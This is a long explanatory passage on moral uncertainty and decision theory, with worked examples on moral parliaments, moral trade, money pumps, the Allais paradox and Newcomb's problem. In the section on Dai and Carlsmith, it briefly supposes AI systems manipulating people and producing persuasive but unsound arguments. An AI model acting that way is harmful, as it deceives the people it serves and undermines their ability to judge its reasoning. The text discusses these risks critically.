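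Viatopia would require less of governments than a worldwide halt to technology, and much of the list would be worth having anyway. But keeping options open can conflict with making institutions hard to overturn. A constitution that protected open debate for a million years would be a form of lock-in, and a religious community that considers the important questions answered might object to it. People who disagree about ethics will often also disagree about which institutions to entrench.

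In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai also argues that people disagree so strongly about which arguments are better that they will not agree on whether a particular system of debate is working. He thinks most people lack the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He also thinks people adopt moral views partly to gain status, and that nobody wants to admit this because doing so lowers their status. His claim about ordinary people's abilities is sweeping, and he offers little evidence for it in these comments. His point about disagreement is harder to answer, since even careful philosophers disagree about basic questions.

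### Weighing several moral theories

Someone who has to act now can treat moral theories somewhat as the would-be sailor treated the condition of her boat. Suppose Nora must decide whether to let a company create digital minds designed to enjoy serving people (act A) or refuse (act B). Her credence is 0.6 in theory 1, on which creating minds that enjoy their lives is good, and 0.4 in theory 2, on which creating contented servants is seriously wrong. Act A scores 10 on theory 1 and −30 on theory 2, and act B scores 0 on both.

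She could follow the theory she finds more likely and choose A, but then it would make no difference how bad A would be if theory 2 were right. Her choice would also depend on how she counts theories. If she noticed that theory 1 came in two versions and gave each a credence of 0.3, theory 2 would become the most likely single theory and she would have to choose B, even though her opinion of A had not changed.

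MacAskill, Ord and the philosopher Krister Bykvist have defended another rule for cases in which the theories' scores are comparable. An act's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory supports choosing it. Nora should pick the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness, the average of its scores weighted by her credences:

Act A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = −6

Act B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0

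So she should refuse, even though she thinks allowing the digital servants is probably right. With these scores, A scores higher overall only if her credence in theory 1 is above 0.75.

The trouble is that the two sets of scores may have no common unit. Doubling all the sailor's utilities changed nothing about her preferences, and someone who believes theory 2 could likewise divide all its scores by ten without changing a single moral judgement. Nora's decision would change, though:

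| Score of A on theory 2 | Expected choiceworthiness of A | What Nora should do |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | −6 | Refuse |
| −15 | 0 | Either |
| −3 | 4.8 | Allow |

One remedy is to rescale each theory's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. On theory 1, A then scores 1 and B scores 0, while on theory 2 the scores are reversed. The weighted totals are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so A wins. With only two options, this method always favours the more likely theory, because it removes any difference in how much is at stake.

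The method can also let an irrelevant option change the choice. Suppose Nora remembers a third option, C, which scores −90 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2. B's rescaled score on theory 1 is now 0.9, almost as high as A's. The new totals are 0.6 for A, 0.94 for B and 0.4 for C. Adding C makes Nora switch from A to B, even though she would never choose C.

Some theories make the problem worse. A theory that only ranks acts provides no numbers to weigh, and one that assigns enormous numbers can overwhelm the others. Suppose Nora moves 0.001 of her credence from theory 1 to a strange theory on which A scores 100,000. The expected choiceworthiness of A rises from −6 to about 94, so a theory she considers almost certainly false determines what she does.

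Expected choiceworthiness is still a useful reminder that a less likely theory can matter more when its stakes are higher. It can guide a decision if one act would be catastrophic on a plausible theory and avoiding it would be only slightly worse on the others. It is much less reliable when the answer depends on an exact exchange rate between theories, as it does in Nora's case.

### The moral parliament

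In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a method he had been working on with Ord that avoids the exchange rate. Nora imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, so theory 1 has 60 delegates and theory 2 has 40. The delegates debate, bargain and vote, and she does what they decide.

If they voted only on the digital servants, the 60 delegates would win and Nora would choose A. The proposal is more interesting when the parliament has several decisions to make. Suppose it must also decide whether to fund a settlement of free digital people. Funding it scores 40 on theory 1 but −10 on theory 2, because the settlement's citizens might later become servants. Rejecting it scores 0 on both.

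A majority that always wins has no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore asks the delegates to act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. If everyone votes for their own side, the delegates treat each proposal as having a 60% chance of passing. The delegates for theory 1 then expect a score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 30, and those for theory 2 expect 0.6 × (−30) + 0.6 × (−10) = −24.

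Now suppose the delegates agree to reject the digital servants and found the settlement. Both sides do better, since theory 1's delegates get 40 instead of 30 and theory 2's get −10 instead of −24. They can reach this deal without comparing a point on one theory with a point on the other. Multiplying all of theory 2's scores by a hundred would make no difference, because its delegates would still prefer the deal.

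The parliament therefore takes strength of conviction into account without a common scale, but only when the delegates have something to trade. Its decisions depend on what else is on the agenda, and different bargaining rules could lead to different deals. Nora would have to choose a rule before she knew what the parliament would decide, much as the woman with nine ideal selves had to choose a voting rule.

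### Trade between people who disagree

People who hold different moral views can bargain with each other, whereas Nora bargains only in her imagination. Suppose Annie cares a great deal about recycling and Bob about litter. If he starts recycling and she stops dropping litter, each will think the world has improved. Ord calls such exchanges moral trade. Neither person has to change their mind or admit any uncertainty.

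Moorhouse and MacAskill think compromise between groups with different values is the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its possible value, if such futures are rare. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other accessible galaxies to the minority. Both groups would then get nearly everything they wanted.

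Trade can also help when two groups want the same resources. Suppose one group values only bliss and the other values only wisdom. If they divide the resources evenly and each pursues its own goal, each gets half of what it could have had with all of them. If they instead pool the resources to create people who are both blissful and wise, and each group gets 80% of what it could have had, both do better. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such outcomes "hybrid goods".

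But groups with similar values can find it hard to trade. Two groups may both want to fill galaxies with worshippers but disagree about which god they should serve, and no hybrid would satisfy both. Either group might find it easier to trade with environmentalists, who want something different.

Trade also does less for people who think that doubling the resources would always be twice as good. If two such groups each have their own very specific idea of the best use of a galaxy, they may gain little from sharing, and what each achieves will depend mostly on how much it owned at the start. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people who value resources this way. They admit the guess is rough, and being altruistic doesn't guarantee that someone's moral view is right.

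Political institutions determine which trades can happen. A majority could ban something that it mildly dislikes and a minority values enormously, without learning what the minority would have offered to keep it legal. If a few people hold all the power, there may be no one to bargain for the best moral views. The timing of trades also matters. People who mainly want ordinary comforts might accept a modest share of the universe today, but once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be for more and more galaxies.

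A system that gives people what they want may also differ from one designed to find out what is right. If ten doctors disagree about a diagnosis, their patient would rather they pooled their evidence than each chose a tenth of her treatment. Trade treats moral disagreement as a conflict of wants, which suits anti-realists better than realists, who think some of the traders are mistaken.

### How threats could undo the gains

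Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, animals suffer. If he agrees, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless. Either way, Bob is worse off than if he had never met her, whereas in a moral trade both people gain.

A few such threats could be enough to cancel the benefits of trade. Suppose people use 99% of all resources well and 1% to carry out threats. If each unit they spend on harm is 100 times as bad as a unit they spend well is good, the total is

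0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

On these numbers, an almost entirely good universe would be slightly worse than an empty one. The ratio of 100 is only an assumption, but many people think that extreme suffering outweighs an equal amount of happiness. Harm might also take fewer resources to produce.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody carried out a threat. Future technology might allow unbreakable contracts, which would help strangers trade but could also make threats more believable. A law against threats would be an obvious solution, but it is unclear whether all the groups would accept or obey one. There is little public research on such threats, partly because writing about them might encourage them.

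Nobody knows how common such threats would be, so any estimate of what trade can achieve is uncertain. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After considering arguments about convergence and trade, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

Someone who expects neither convergence nor successful trade might decide to seek power for herself. Moorhouse and MacAskill think she would usually have more effect by improving the world's chances. In one scenario, nobody's values converge and she starts with a billionth of the world's power. If she multiplied it a hundredfold over her life, she would raise the value of the future by about a millionth of what she could achieve with total control. In another scenario, many different beings would converge on the same values, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving.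 She could do as much good there by raising that chance by one in a hundred thousand, and they think an individual could raise it by more. The comparison depends on their guesses about what one person can accomplish and assumes the convergent scenario is reasonably likely.

### Dai's case for metaphilosophy

Whether people wait, weigh theories or bargain, they will need better philosophy. They could ask AI systems to do much of it. Dai thinks this is dangerous unless someone first makes progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good or bad.

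In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai considers five ways a world with advanced AI could get philosophy right. Researchers could solve the important problems in advance, or understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it into a machine. AI systems could learn philosophical reasoning from humans. Humanity could hold a long reflection. Or AI systems could obey their users and keep them safe while the users who care about philosophy work on it. Dai expects something to go wrong with each of these. A reader objected that people who say there are only a few ways to do something often lack imagination. Dai replied that the repeated failure to find an easy way is at least some evidence that the problem is hard.

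Dai explains the difficulty in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* by comparing philosophy with mathematics. Mathematicians can end a dispute by producing and checking a proof, but philosophers can always add another argument or objection, and no fixed number of rounds is sure to be enough. If every argument attracted three replies, the tenth round would contain 59,049 replies. Dai also compares philosophy to a computer that keeps revising its answer and may eventually settle on the right one, but never indicates that it has finished.

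Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing arguments, judging them, and changing how one proposes and judges later arguments in response to those already heard. Maya did the third when the pond argument altered her response to the friendship argument. An AI system might learn to judge arguments from examples of human judgements. But it would have few examples of good new ideas to learn from, and nobody can observe all the changes inside a philosopher's mind. Dai worries that a system trained only to judge arguments would reach different conclusions than humans would have.

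For similar reasons, Dai has warned for years that AI could be "differentially bad at philosophy". Developers train these systems with huge amounts of data or with feedback that is quick and easy to get. A program can check a proof or run a piece of code, but no program can check a theory of justice. AI systems could therefore speed up science and technology much more than the philosophy needed to use them well. Dai thinks they could even slow philosophy down, by becoming better at producing persuasive arguments than sound ones. He wants developers to pause now, while there is still time to work on the problem, and he thinks an early pause would make later ones easier.

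However, Dai has also noticed that philosophy could advance faster than science once thinking takes few resources, because scientists often have to wait for experiments and philosophers mostly do not. The gap therefore need not keep growing, though speed would not help much if the AI systems were reasoning badly.

One critic accepted that philosophy was hard but thought AI systems that accept human correction could help people solve metaphilosophy too. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is a branch of philosophy, so systems that are bad at philosophy may not help much with it. The critic suspected that humans are only barely capable of philosophy, which might leave AI more room to improve there than in technology. Neither had much evidence, and both were partly guessing about AI systems that did not yet exist.

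In the discussion of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a reader raised a deeper objection, that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. Dai accepts the possibility and wishes more people would study it. If the reader is right, nobody can find the correct method and hand it to a machine. But another participant pointed out that people would still have reason to decide which methods they endorse before they delegate.

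### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, agrees that AI systems will need to be good at philosophy but sets a lower standard. He thinks a good future probably depends on right answers about consciousness, ethics and decision theory, but he doesn't think this means anyone has to find them now, or even know what procedure would. He writes that "we need to take the next few steps well" without knowing the whole path. He works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

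Carlsmith's argument relies on the fact that people survive most of their philosophical mistakes. For example, they misjudge whether a remark was dishonest, or argue for decades about the moral status of a fetus. Such errors can do great harm, but people can often correct them later. He thinks the mistakes that threaten the whole future are those that send civilisation permanently down the wrong path.

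Carlsmith admits that some mistakes of this kind could come early. Suppose an AI system knows that a woman will approve a plan if it is described one way and reject it if it is described another way. The system cannot avoid influencing her, and asking her which description to use raises the same problem. To avoid manipulating her, it needs a good understanding of what counts as manipulation in cases no human has faced. He thinks that if AI systems systematically manipulated people, they could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Early decisions about settling space might also be hard to reverse.

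In such cases, the AI has to extend a familiar concept to an unfamiliar situation, and Carlsmith doubts that there is always one correct way to do so. For example, people deciding whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments could extend their existing moral practices in several ways and reach different answers. Someone may still want an AI to extend concepts her way because it is her own, even if she can't describe it and a differently evolved species would use another. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy, and does not assume that good philosophy would be the same for every intelligent being.

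Carlsmith recognises that the same reasoning applies to differences between humans. In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai argues that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers disagree so much. An AI developer could impose one tradition on everyone without their consent, or somehow reproduce the whole range of human traditions, including their errors. Dai finds both options unacceptable and thinks a compromise between them would be no better. Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy to use with the question of whose instructions an AI should follow, and does not try to answer either.

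Dai and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how many early mistakes would be permanent. Carlsmith's standard is more achievable, and it fits the way people have always dealt with unsettled questions. But it requires people to recognise an irreversible step before they take it. Dai fears that by the time anyone notices how bad AI systems are at philosophy, it will be too late to stop.

### Training and testing AI philosophers

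Some people think that AI could become good at philosophy without a full theory of it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that natural selection gave humans a general ability to reason, which they can use on questions like the nature of time, even though it did not favour people who had true beliefs about that subject. General intelligence might let AI do the same. This argument will not persuade someone who doubts that humans have much philosophical knowledge.

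He describes one plan as an escalating ladder. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce, so human philosophers would first train AI systems to be slightly better at philosophy than they are. Those systems would train the next generation, and so on. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion.

The ladder's weakness is that later generations can inherit errors. Suppose there is a 5% chance at each rung that the graders reward a persuasive but unsound habit of reasoning. After ten rungs, the chance that this has happened at least once is about 40%. Training several systems separately and comparing their answers could expose some errors, but not those they all learned from the same human philosophers, whose judgements change with the order in which cases are presented. Graders might also reject true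 conclusions because they seem weird, and so lock in mediocre values.

Carl Shulman has suggested another plan, in which researchers would train AI systems to reason in different ways, with some giving more weight to intuitions, for example, and others to simplicity. They would test the systems on checkable questions, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then trust the most successful systems on questions that nobody can check. This addresses Dai's worry about feedback, but it works only if the ways of reasoning that succeed on checkable questions also succeed in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions, which such tests might not detect.

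The philosopher Timothy Williamson would probably be more optimistic about this step. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* explains that he regards philosophy as a science that differs less from the others than most philosophers believe. In his view, it is a non-natural science, like mathematics and computer science. If he is right, systems that become very good at those subjects have a better chance of becoming good at philosophy too.

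Direct tests of AI systems' philosophical reasoning have begun to appear. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports how well language models judge philosophical arguments. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models did better than smaller ones. For instance, GPT-5 ranked above GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 above Claude Opus 3. The researchers had worried that newer models might do worse because safety training could make them less willing to question widely accepted ideas. Some models accepted bad arguments too easily, and giving them worked examples prevented only some of these failures.

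This is evidence that philosophical judgement improves at least somewhat with general progress in AI. It does not settle whether AI is improving as quickly at philosophy as at mathematics, because a ranking of models has no common scale with progress in another field. The test also covers only the second of Dai's three activities, judging arguments. A model could agree with expert raters about every argument in the set and still propose nothing new, or share the raters' mistakes.

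*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that is closer to philosophy in practice. Judges who work from the same statutes and precedents can reach different decisions because they have different views about what law is. One task tests whether a model understands these views, and another tests whether it can apply them in legal reasoning. A model that did well on both could help a judge see what her own philosophy implies for a new case, though she would still have to decide whether to keep that philosophy.

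## Whether research can settle which theory of rational choice is right

Carlsmith thought a good future might depend on decision theory, among other subjects. Decision theory's standard account of an ideally rational agent is expected utility theory, but anyone who dislikes one of its axioms can ask why she should obey it. Defenders often answer by describing traders who could take money from people who break the axioms. Philosophers also test theories of choice against their judgements about particular cases. Psychologists and economists ask whether ordinary people accept the axioms once they understand them.

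### Money pumps

Suppose Ines is comparing three bicycles, and prefers whichever of two is better on at least two of the qualities she cares about.

| Bicycle | Speed | Comfort | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Blue | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Green | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

This sensible-looking rule gives her circular preferences. She prefers red to blue, blue to green, and green to red.

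Ines owns the red bicycle. A dealer offers her the green one in exchange for the red one and £1, and she accepts. He then trades her the blue one for the green one, and the red one for the blue one, charging £1 each time. She ends up with the bicycle she started with and £3 less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

Ines can avoid this if she knows what the dealer is planning. She can see that if she holds the blue bicycle, she will pay to swap it for the red one. Trading green for blue would therefore leave her with red, and she prefers green to red. So she makes the first swap, refuses the second, and has paid £1 for a bicycle she likes better than her old one.

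But a cleverer dealer can exploit her foresight. He offers to leave her alone with the red bicycle if she pays him £1 now. If she doesn't pay, he will offer her the blue one and, if she refuses, the green one, both free. Ines knows she would accept green at the end, because she prefers it to red. When he offers blue, she would therefore be choosing between blue and green, and would take blue. Her choice now is between red for £1 and blue for free, so she pays. Yet she could have kept the red bicycle for free by refusing both offers.

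She might decide in advance to refuse both offers and then stick to that plan. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since she would have to turn down the green bicycle at a moment when she prefers it. Another reply is that such dealers are rare. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite an argument that competitive markets would eliminate them. This reply misses the example's main purpose, which is to show that Ines's preferences lead her to pay for something she could have had for free. The argument against her preferences still needs the premise that a rational person would never do that. Most people find this premise plausible, but it is a judgement about rationality that the dealer's profits could not prove.

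### Gaps in a person's preferences

Completeness is harder to defend in this way. Suppose Omar has won a trip to Japan with £100 of spending money, and someone offers him a piano instead. He doesn't prefer either prize. If he were indifferent between them, taking away the £100 would make him prefer the piano, because he prefers the trip with the money to the trip without it. But he still wouldn't prefer the piano, so he isn't indifferent.

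Omar has nothing against the swap, so he accepts the piano. Someone then offers him the trip without the £100 in exchange for the piano. He has no preference here either, but if he accepts, he will have lost £100 for nothing. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness with a money pump argument and then relies on completeness when he argues for transitivity, continuity and independence.

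Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe Elliott Thornley's reply that Omar can avoid the loss by never accepting an option he likes less than one he has already turned down. He turned down the trip with £100, so he refuses the trip without the money and keeps the piano. Sami Petersen has developed this idea into a formal rule that protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

Omar's policy requires him to take the past into account. Suppose his neighbour has the same preferences but received her piano as a gift. She may swap it for the trip without the money, but Omar may not. Gustafsson thinks that what it is rational to do now depends only on the options still open, in which case Omar and his neighbour should be free to do the same things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that Omar's easy escape counts against this principle. A money pump cannot settle their disagreement, because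 Omar doesn't lose any money.

The policy makes Omar behave more like someone with complete preferences over time. Once he has given up the trip with £100, he acts as if he preferred the piano to the trip without the £100. But this does not show that he was irrational to have no preference at the start. Many decision theorists require only that a person's preferences could be completed without contradiction.

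Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond to a common view in AI research that any sufficiently intelligent system will act as if it maximises expected utility. They argue that even if the axioms of expected utility theory were requirements of rationality, obeying them could take more computation than it is worth. They also think the theory predicts little by itself, because one can describe even an "agent" that does nothing as maximising some utility function. And they don't think designers should always aim for complete preferences. An AI adviser that ranked every possible career might steer its users towards one before they had formed a preference of their own.

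They keep their arguments brief and do not present them as decisive, but they make a good case that people can avoid exploitation without complete preferences. Filling the gaps in someone's preferences might still help them choose better for other reasons. Circular preferences are much harder to defend than gaps, so a person could reject completeness and still accept that Ines has to change her mind about something.

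### Allais and the value of certainty

The French economist Maurice Allais used judgements about particular choices to argue against the independence axiom. A version of his example uses a lottery in which one of 100 tickets is drawn at random. The table shows what four gambles pay.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
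| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C, because both will probably pay nothing and D has a much larger prize. No utility function allows both choices. If u is the utility of a prize and u(nothing) is 0, then:

A over B: u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m), so 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m)

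D over C: 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m)

These inequalities contradict each other, however much or little someone cares about money.

Over lunch at a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais gave Leonard Savage two choices of this kind, and Savage's answers violated one of the axioms of his own theory. He later thought about the tickets one group at a time. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so he decided they should not affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, C is identical to A and D is identical to B. Though he still felt drawn to his original answer, Savage therefore switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

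Allais thought a prudent person could reasonably refuse to consider the tickets separately. Tickets 12 to 100 matter to her because in A they combine with the others to guarantee a million dollars. Some defenders of expected utility theory accept that her choices are reasonable but redescribe the outcomes. Winning nothing after giving up a certain million may feel much worse than winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have paid nothing anyway. If these count as different outcomes, her choices no longer break the axiom. But someone could excuse almost any choice this way, so the defenders need a rule about which feelings count as part of an outcome, and that rule would be another judgement about what it is reasonable to care about.

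Savage could also have made his choices consistent by switching from A to B. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, make the same point about people with circular preferences, whose breach of an axiom shows that at least one choice has to change but not which one. They think Savage's reasoning was sound as a way of changing his own mind, because he thought about the gambles until he no longer preferred D, rather than starting from the belief that rationality required him to obey the axiom. They deny that this entitles economists to identify and correct other people's errors, as some supporters of "nudging" hope to do. An economist who knows only that Ines's preferences are circular does not know which bicycle to nudge her towards.

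Judgements about cases therefore work here much as they do in ethics. Daniel could give up either his judgement about pushing the hiker or the principle it contradicted, and Savage could give up either his preference for D or his axiom. Such examples show that people cannot keep everything they find plausible, but they don't determine what to give up.

### Newcomb's problem

The Allais choices concern how to value gambles with known probabilities, whereas Newcomb's problem concerns which probabilities a person should use when her choice is itself evidence about the world.

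A woman can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. His predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that she makes a particular choice:

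One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

On this theory, she should take one box. Under causal decision theory, she should consider only what her choice can bring about, and it cannot change what the predictor did yesterday. Taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whether the closed box holds the million ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or is empty ($1,000 instead of nothing). So under causal decision theory she should take both, however likely she thinks it is that the closed box is full.

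Supporters of taking one box point out that people who choose as they recommend usually become millionaires. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has decided to reward people who choose irrationally, and that each of those millionaires could have had another $1,000. The two sides agree about all the facts, including how much money everyone will get. Supporters of one box compare people who take one box with people who take both, while causal theorists compare what the same person would get from each choice. Each theory does better by its own comparison, so letting people play the game would not show which theory is right.

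Both theories also have awkward cases. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. A woman who enjoys smoking would not protect herself by stopping, since she already has the gene or doesn't. But stopping would be evidence that she lacks the gene, so under evidential decision theory it seems she should stop. The theory's defenders answer that she can judge her risk from her craving for cigarettes, and that after that, her choice gives her no further evidence.

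The philosopher Andy Egan devised a difficult case for causal decision theory. Paul can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live with them than die. He is almost sure that he isn't a psychopath, and almost sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Since pressing the button cannot turn him into a psychopath, causal decision theory in its simplest form implies that he should press it. Many people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem think he shouldn't.

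Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer describe a seller who makes money from causal decision theorists. He offers two boxes at $1 each, and a customer may buy at most one. Yesterday he put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy, and his predictions are right 75% of the time. The customer knows that at least one box contains $3, so she must give one of them at least a 50% chance of containing it. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so under causal decision theory she should buy it. But people who buy a box find $3 in it only 25% of the time, so they lose 25 cents on average. People who think a choice should be judged by how those who make it usually fare find this loss persuasive, as they do the one-boxers' fortunes.

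Other theories are meant to combine the strengths of both. Under functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, people should choose as if they were setting the result of their decision process everywhere it occurs, including in a predictor's model of them. The woman should therefore take one box, because the predictor's forecast depends on how she decides. She may also smoke, because her genes do not depend on how she decides. But the theory needs a way to distinguish a forecast that models her decision process from one that is merely correlated with what she does.

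In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and 31% towards taking one. In their 2009 survey, about six in ten specialists in decision theory favoured both boxes and about a quarter favoured one. Specialists know the arguments best, but people who find causal reasoning convincing may also be more likely to enter the field. The specialists' stronger preference for both boxes is therefore only modest evidence for causal decision theory.

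### Asking people whether they accept the axioms

Savage changed his mind after thinking about his axiom. If most people did the same, their original choices would look like mistakes and the axiom like a standard they accept. The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a test of this kind, defining behaviour as rational for a person if she doesn't want to change it after seeing an analysis of it.

Slovic and Tversky ran such a test in 1974. They gave 29 people a version of the Allais choices, without real money. Those who had obeyed the axiom then read an argument for Allais's position, and those who had broken it read an argument for Savage's. When they chose again, 17 of the 29 made the choices Allais had defended. In a second experiment, other people rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher but make the choices Savage recommended.

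Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real payments. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who had broken the axiom to obey it. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it broke it after reading the opposing argument, so the share of people breaking the axiom stayed at about 41%. The arguments changed how people broke it. At the end, 50 people made Allais's choices, and only 11 broke the axiom in the opposite way, which nobody had defended. It seems that people correct choices they cannot justify, but that many consider a liking for certainty a good enough reason to break the axiom.

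Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a result more favourable to Savage by asking about the axioms in general terms. They invited 110 people, mostly students, to let rules choose gambles for them. The rule for transitivity, for example, would choose A over C for anyone who had chosen A over B and B over C. People accepted the rules based on six standard axioms about 85% of the time, but accepted rules that required the opposite choices only about 10% of the time, so they were not simply agreeing to everything.

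Nielsen and Rehbeck then had the same people choose between gambles selected to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it no less often than those who had not. When people's choices conflicted with an axiom they had accepted, the researchers showed them each conflict and let them change their choices, give up the axiom, or leave both as they were. The table shows what they did, along with results for independence from a separate online study of 500 people. The few not shown in the table changed their choices in some other way.

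| Rule | Changed the gambles | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

These figures support transitivity much more strongly than independence, the axiom that Allais disputed. In the online study, people who had accepted independence were no more likely to change their gambles to fit it than people who had accepted its opposite were to change theirs to fit that. More people had accepted independence (75%) than its opposite (25%), so the rule had some appeal. But the revisions give little evidence that people saw their gambles as mistakes. Many people may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired, and Nielsen and Rehbeck found some signs of this.

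Some researchers expect people to accept a sound principle more readily the better they understand it. A research plan on Grantome, a database of research grants, calls this the "understanding/acceptance" principle. The online study gives it mixed support. People who did better on questions about the instructions were more likely to accept the independence axiom at the start. Participants also worked on puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Among below-average scorers, 36% changed their gambles to fit the axiom and 17% gave it up. Above-average scorers were about equally likely to do either, at 27% and 30%. It is odd that they were so willing to give up the axiom if reflective people tend to see why it is right.

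Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the earlier design had made the axioms look too attractive. Participants had seen the axioms next to absurd alternatives, and could revise their choices only if they had accepted an axiom and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues showed 237 people four axioms without the absurd alternatives and let everyone revise any of their answers. They also displayed the gambles in a way that showed why someone might want to break an axiom.

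One example compares two gambles. The first pays €30 with probability 20%, €9 with probability 42% and otherwise nothing. The second also has a 20% chance of €30, but only a 38% chance of €9. The first is plainly better on these figures. But a single random number determines what both gambles pay, and for 20 of the 100 possible numbers the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who would bitterly regret missing the €30 might choose the second.

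Under these conditions, acceptance of the axioms ranged from 40% to 83%. About a quarter of the results were violations that the researchers could classify clearly, and they judged 70% of these intentional and 30% mistakes. They could classify almost half of the people in the group, and 52% of those people had intentionally broken at least one axiom.

Herweg and colleagues may have overcorrected. They chose most of the gambles because earlier studies had found that people break the axioms when facing them, so the results do not show how often people reject the axioms in ordinary life. They also counted a violation as intentional if someone ended up without the rule and made choices that broke it. That would include a person who dislikes letting any rule choose for her and couldn't be bothered to revise anything. Together, the two studies suggest that people's verdicts depend heavily on whether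 the experiment draws attention to the appeal of an axiom or to the reasons for breaking it.

A better experiment could present both equally well, but Gilboa's test would still make rationality relative to each person, so Savage would be irrational to choose D and Allais would not. Some people may be content with that, but those who want a single standard for everyone would need to explain why a majority of students should decide it, when a majority can be wrong about a mathematical puzzle.

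### Which norm should score a reasoning task

In mathematics, at least, everyone seems to agree on what counts as a mistake. One puzzle in the online study is of a type that began with a famous question: if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, and psychologists mark 10 cents wrong without debating which rules of algebra apply.

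In other tasks, it is less clear which answer is right. In a task devised by Peter Wason, people see four cards marked A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other. In classical logic the answer is A and 7, since only an A paired with a number other than 2 would break the rule. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater propose that people should turn over the cards they can expect to learn the most from, which depends on how common As and 2s are. In some logics with three truth values, the answer is to turn over only the A.

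Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans concluded that psychologists have no principled way to choose among such norms and should stop marking answers right or wrong. Others want to keep only norms that take account of people's goals and limitations. Dewey, in *Arbitrating Norms for Reasoning Tasks*, thinks both sides have misunderstood the problem, because the instructions for a well-designed task specify, explicitly or implicitly, what counts as a solution. Wason's instructions rule out Oaksford and Chater's norm because he asked people to find out whether the rule was true, not to learn as much as possible, and didn't give them the probabilities they would need to apply that norm.

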